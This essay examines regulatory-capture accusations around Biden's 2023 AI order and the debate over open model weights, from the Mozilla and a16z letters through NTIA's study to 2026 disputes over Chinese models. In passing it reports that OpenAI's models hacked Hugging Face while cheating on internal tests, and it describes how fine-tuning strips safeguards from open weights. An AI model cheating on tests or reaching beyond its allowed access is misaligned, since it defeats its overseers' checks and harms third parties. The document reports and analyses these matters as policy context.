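In its first months, the order did close to the opposite of what the argument predicts. Because of the 10^26 threshold, its reporting duties would reach the richest companies first. Elon Musk, who had recently founded xAI, replied to Ng that the risk came from computing clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage." The order required no license, and Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* concluded that the order created more paperwork for developers but no real hurdles.

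Ben Horowitz, a16z's other co-founder, disagreed. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), he called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture," including its approach to open-source software. The order only asked a Commerce Department agency to study the risks and benefits of open models and recommend what to do. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, told Platformer that the government was still watching the debate over open and closed models. Horowitz's complaint therefore makes more sense as a prediction. Altman did support licensing, and open developers had reason to fear that the study would lead to restrictions. Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* went further, calling the whole order "a clear case of regulatory capture."

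A milder version of the charge fits the facts better. Platformer wrote that the industry was "being regulated largely on its own terms," since the order built on voluntary commitments that 15 companies had already made. A law that copies a large company's existing practices can help that company, because it requires no changes from it and forces competitors to catch up. But Meta had signed the same commitments, and LeCun told the Senate that they reflected things "we have been building into our products for years," so any such advantage would have gone to Meta too.

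Lobbying records support the suspicion that companies influenced AI policy, but they do not show that this influence favored strict rules. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry. These figures include companies on every side of the regulation debate. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loosely coordinated campaign against strict safety rules, led by IBM and Meta, that included Nvidia, a16z and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign had already persuaded key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Bengio also mentions powerful lobbies against regulation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

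Horowitz told Axios that his side had been too quiet in the first round, which he called "definitely our fault," and that a16z was preparing to make political donations. So the labs may well have had more influence than open developers in 2023. That would explain why Horowitz felt shut out, but unequal influence is regulatory capture only if it leads to rules that harm the public.

The order did not last long enough to test the prediction fully. The United States never adopted the licensing that LeCun and Ng feared, yet a few rich companies still train the largest models. The cost of training is probably a better explanation than regulation. Some companies have also closed their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba, long a major publisher of open models, withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen3.7-Max in 2026, apparently to earn more from it, according to The Batch's *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges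 Google for Third Place*. LeCun was right to worry about concentration, but he overestimated how much regulation would contribute to it.

### What policy experts thought

The most careful study of the question is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference on AI and ethics. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad rule that no company asked for is not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies supported.

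Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture more broadly than LeCun did. He had in mind the classic model, associated with the economist George Stigler, in which established companies support strict rules to keep out newcomers. Wei and colleagues also count cases in which companies weaken or prevent rules.

In January and February 2024, while Biden's order was in force, researchers conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

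| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and partnerships | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
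| Media capture | Influence how the press covers AI | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were skeptical. One said developers were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialize their products successfully, a reason that no longer holds. An economist said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs," because the cost already keeps most companies out. That argument is persuasive for companies training the largest models, but less so for small companies adapting existing ones.

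The experts gave examples of agenda-setting from both camps. Some pointed to voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, which might become the template for legislation. Others pointed to claims that regulation would let China win, or that governments must leave open source alone because it drives economic growth. One expert added that a16z's promise to fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy" had struck many elected officials as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two brought up the open developer Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

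Most interviewees did not think US policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. They doubt the sincerity of some accusations that serve the accuser's interests, and cite LeCun, Andreessen and a16z among their examples. They also observe that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. This fits poorly with the 2023 charge, because a company hoping to use strict rules against its competitors would have little reason to be less supportive in private.

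The study is limited because the researchers found some of the experts through personal referrals, and because the counts show in how many interviews experts identified a channel as important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Still, the experts knew the policy process well, and few of them recognized the danger LeCun and Ng had described.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, this time against Anthropic. By May 2026 he had founded a company, AMI Labs, and was telling people, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they profit from making their products look powerful. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that he was criticizing Amodei's forecasts of job losses. This accusation is about selling products, so executives would have a reason to exaggerate even if no regulation followed. LeCun's view is harder to dismiss as company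 policy because he has kept arguing it since leaving Meta, though he now runs a competitor of the companies he criticizes.

Ng has moved further, though in June 2026 he still complained in The Batch of lobbying for regulatory capture based on "science-fiction narratives" such as extinction. Anthropic's Mythos model had become very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Ng called the prospect of attackers exploiting them "a legitimate risk." He accepted Trump's new order on frontier models as a reasonable compromise, but said it was a close call. Automated hacking was one of the three dangers listed in Biden's order, so Ng's concession means that at least this part of the 2023 warnings was more than a pretext, although he concluded that a real danger gives lobbyists a stronger argument.

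The July 2026 proposals from Hassabis, Altman and Amodei are the best evidence so far for the original charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the three men, the same ones LeCun had named, as converging on regulation. Their companies have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. This is the third step of the argument, and it threatens small developers more than anything in Biden's order did. Whether it comes true depends on which models would need certification. A rule limited to the most expensive ones would spare most startups, as the 2023 threshold did.

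## Two letters in defense of open models

Ben Horowitz objected to the order's approach to open-source software, although the order did not stop anyone from publishing a model. In the week of the order and the Bletchley summit, Mozilla and a16z each organized a letter defending open models, and Yann LeCun signed both. Both letters argued that openness makes AI safer, but Mozilla's organizers wanted the government to regulate AI, while a16z mainly wanted it to hold back.

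### What the order said about open models

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that someone could easily modify to do dangerous tasks well. This wording matters most for open models, because anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded.

According to Section 4.6 of the order's Federal Register text, publishing these models' weights can greatly help innovation but also creates serious security risks, such as people removing a model's safeguards. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to consult the public and report to him. Officials had to ask about the risks of people retraining open models, the benefits for research (including safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

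The section imposed no restrictions, but officials could recommend them. Section 4.4 also called for recommendations from the Department of Homeland Security on overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Developers of open models therefore had good reason to try to influence the policies that followed.

The day after Biden signed the order, Narayanan and colleagues argued that it was good for openness on balance. They sorted the policies that could affect open AI into six categories and found provisions from all but one in the order. The exception was licensing and liability, which they considered the most harmful to openness. A developer who is liable for everything other people do with a model cannot safely publish it, and nobody can guarantee that every copy of an open model will watermark its output.

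Narayanan and colleagues did not consider the reporting duty a serious obstacle, because every open model at the time was far below the compute threshold. They welcomed the order's support for competition and for a shared computing resource for academic researchers. They also warned that the reports could lead to licensing, and that much would depend on how agencies carried out the order.

### The Mozilla statement

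Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has fewer than 400 words and does not mention the order or the summit. The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but reply that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous." They call the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst." The statement does not address the more moderate view that the most dangerous models should be kept private even if secrecy is not the only protection.

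The argument about scrutiny comes from ordinary open-source software. Outsiders read the code and find a flaw, the maintainers fix it, and users install the new version. This works less well for AI models. The weights are billions of numbers, and people cannot tell what the model will do by reading them. Releasing a corrected version also doesn't stop someone from using the flawed one because it helps with a crime.

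Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, published on November 7, 2023, points out that open source has already caught critical bugs in tools for AI development. Those tools are ordinary software, so the example says little about models. Mark Surman, the Mozilla Foundation president who co-wrote the piece, gave the Senate a better example the next day. Researchers had used open models to develop a method of testing chatbots' safety filters, and it also worked on popular proprietary chatbots. Without open models, the companies might have learned of this weakness later. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation on open models, noted in its request for comment the argument that people can also use open models to develop attacks on closed ones. Whether such research improves safety depends on whether companies repair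 their filters before attackers exploit them.

The statement also warns that rushing into the "wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. It asks for investment in open approaches to support independent research into AI's capabilities and risks, increase public scrutiny, and lower barriers for new companies. The call for public scrutiny includes helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems, which suggests that the signatories did not oppose every kind of government register of large models.

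More than 1,500 people had signed by November 7, and the total later reached 1,821. The signers included France's digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, known for their research on bias in AI, signed alongside LeCun and Andrew Ng. Commercial interests were also well represented, with signatures from Anjney Midha of a16z and three people from Mistral, including its lobbyist Cédric O.

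The signatories acknowledged having "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released." Ng, for instance, wanted the government to regulate applications and leave general models alone. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told senators to be skeptical of that idea. He described a company that adapts a large lab's model into a mental health chatbot, which gives harmful advice. Either company might be at fault, and the lab is often better placed to correct problems that began in its original training. The long list of names shows that many kinds of people valued openness, but it is not evidence that they supported any particular rule.

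Surman wanted binding rules, a federal privacy law, and tougher enforcement of competition law. He opposed restrictive licensing because it would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI. He wanted open developers to face oversight, but thought the law should treat a small nonprofit differently from a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy. He also warned that powerful companies were using openness as a "facade." In *A Third Way on AI*, he and his co-author praised the order and its consultation on open models but were less happy with the summit, where they saw too much reliance on companies regulating themselves and some interest in licensing.

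### The a16z letter

The venture firm a16z sent its letter to Biden on November 3. The signatories included Marc Andreessen, Horowitz, LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, and a16z partner Martin Casado. McNamara (2023), who also signed the letter, summarized it in *Open Source AI*. He wrote that the order's broad definitions threatened innovation and could cause the United States to lose its financial and military lead. He also wrote that open models let people find and correct biases and vulnerabilities, while closed ones often lack oversight. The signatories asked the administration to keep talking to them and to protect a competitive, secure AI industry.

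An essay in Hardcore Software that linked to the letter explained the complaint about definitions. The order took its definition of AI from a 2020 law that funded research. The essay argued that a broad definition does little harm in a spending program but a great deal in a document that imposes restrictions, and that this one would cover a 1981 spreadsheet that gave advice on buying stocks. It also claimed that "everything that exists already fits" the order's description of dual-use models, because existing chatbots and even the internet could help with the dangerous tasks listed.

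The point about spreadsheets is probably correct, but the order did not require anyone to report a spreadsheet, because its reporting duties for models depended on the much narrower dual-use definition. The worry about that definition is more serious, because "easily modified" is vague and almost any open model can be modified. The essay compared the definition to the US government's earlier attempt to treat encryption software as a munition, which opponents mocked by printing the code on T-shirts. If officials had used the definition to ban the publication of model weights, the dispute would have become one about free speech.

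The a16z letter also claimed that the "black box" problem had been "resolved." AI models are called black boxes because even their developers cannot fully explain why they produce a given answer. *Lies and deception* (Lovely and a co-author, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's head of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, called this claim "massively against the scientific consensus." The firm had made the same claim in written evidence to the UK Parliament. Casado later retracted the claim. Carmack also accepted that it was false and said he had not proofread the letter.

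The mistake weakened the letter's argument about safety. If researchers could explain a model's behavior from its weights, they might find dangerous abilities before anyone used them, and publishing the weights would let many more people look. They cannot, so publishing the weights lets outsiders run more experiments but does not guarantee that they will find those abilities. The letter's arguments about competition and innovation do not depend on the mistaken claim.

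Lovely and his co-author accused a16z of lying again in 2024, in its campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. The firm said the bill's emergency shutdown provision would end open-source AI, since a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill had never required developers to do so and that he had amended it to remove any doubt. SB 1047 did not require developers to shut down every copy of a model, a rule that would have made open release impossible.

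Mozilla's organizers and a16z also disagreed about Biden's order, which a16z treated as a threat from the start, while Mozilla thought the consultation could lead to good rules. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in the discussion *The State of American AI Policy*, looked back on executive orders that "chilled innovation" and complained that people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk. Midha had signed Mozilla's statement but evidently did not share its organizers' opinion of the order.

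### Removing safeguards and recalling weights

The main objection to both letters is that publishing weights gives up two kinds of control. The first is control over the model's behavior. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing, and the model will keep most of what it knows. Narayanan and colleagues accept that "bad actors can fine tune away the alignment." NTIA added that the computing power needed for this kept shrinking, and that nobody monitors how people use open models. It said this could make it easier to produce fake intimate images and mass disinformation, for example.

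A developer that releases a model's weights also cannot undo the release. Mozilla's reply that people abuse closed models too is correct but doesn't address this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on internal tests (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The incident shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety, but OpenAI could still restrict or switch off the models afterward, which the publisher of an open model could not do.

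Narayanan and colleagues would rather protect the things that attackers target. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers, governments can authenticate their announcements, and software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and colleagues argue that automated tools for finding flaws have favored defenders, because defenders can fix a program before releasing it. These defenses are useful whether or not the attacker's model is open. They work best when the defender can act quickly, which is easier with a software update than with a new vaccine.

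### The government's study

On March 25, 2024, two days before NTIA's comment deadline, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter with nearly 50 signatories. They included science policy think tanks, campaigners against housing discrimination and well-known computer scientists. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories asked officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what closed models already make possible. Publishing a model adds little danger if a similar closed chatbot would give a criminal the same help. The signatories cited research from Stanford and Princeton that found limited evidence of new risks.

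This is a sensible test, but finding limited evidence of a risk does little to show that the risk is small, particularly while the most capable models are still closed. The letter also called for policy to focus more on applications than on models, which brought Mozilla closer to Ng's position than Surman had been in November.

The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) also cites research by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that auditors can attack, interpret and retrain a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. This is good evidence for giving auditors the weights but weaker evidence for publishing them, because a company can share them with auditors privately.

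The report came out at the end of July. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was too little evidence on marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, and also too little to rule out restrictions in the future. A ban would have made it harder to gather that evidence. NTIA instead recommended a continuing process:

1. Collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, including audits that the government could make compulsory where it had the authority.
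2. Compare that evidence with warning thresholds set in advance for each risk.
3. Act if a threshold is crossed, for example by requiring a license or allowing access to a model only through its developer's servers.

NTIA thought officials should watch closed models especially carefully, because their abilities tend to appear in open models later. It called the delay the "policymaking runway." Restrictions work best during this period, since it may be impossible to remove an ability once someone has published a model with it. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks.

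NTIA also found that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was too narrow in some respects, even if its wording about modification was too broad. The a16z signatories had not emphasized this narrowness. Meta's Llama 3 8B has too few parameters to meet the definition, but it outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

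Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, told Fortune (2024) that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and that the report took a more balanced view. Horowitz had told Axios that February that the order's approach to open source was regulatory capture, but the report that the order required recommended no restrictions, which was roughly what both letters had asked for. Trump rescinded the order less than six months after the report, so nobody learned whether the monitoring would have worked or whether a later Democratic administration would have used it to justify limits.

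### The 2026 letter

The argument returned in July 2026, this time over Chinese models. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that competed with the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reported that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of such models. A White House official had said that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable 5's answers.

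On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restrictions. Its 25 original signatories included a16z, Mozilla, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. They conceded more than the Mozilla signatories had in 2023, writing that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and cannot easily trace or reverse modified versions. They still thought openness might be "one of the most important paths to AI safety," since defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed models would be single points of failure. They asked for computing power and shared data for startups and researchers, and for no premature restrictions. These requests resemble those in a16z's 2023 letter more than those in Mozilla's.

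Reports conflicted about whether OpenAI had signed. On July 24, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both absent, which was true of the original list. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. By August 3, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

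Forlini doubted that the signatories were acting on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, companies like Replit save money by using open models, and OpenAI may have feared government control over its own releases. In 2023, LeCun had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of lobbying for regulatory capture. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese competitors, even though Anthropic sells access to closed models and would have profited from one.

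In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good." He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or the Chinese military. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities.

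Amodei disagreed with the letter's argument about safety. He thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense could take years. He wanted tests to settle this. Testers would have to remove an open model's safeguards first, because a determined attacker would do the same. The order had allowed for this problem in its phrase about models that someone could easily modify.

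Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it." It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average. If a closed model showed a dangerous ability, officials would have about four months to notice it, agree on a response and put it into effect before an open model caught up. Biden had given the Commerce Department nearly nine months just to write its report. American restrictions would also do little by themselves, because Chinese companies now publish many of the leading open models. Both NTIA and Amodei concluded that effective controls would need international cooperation.
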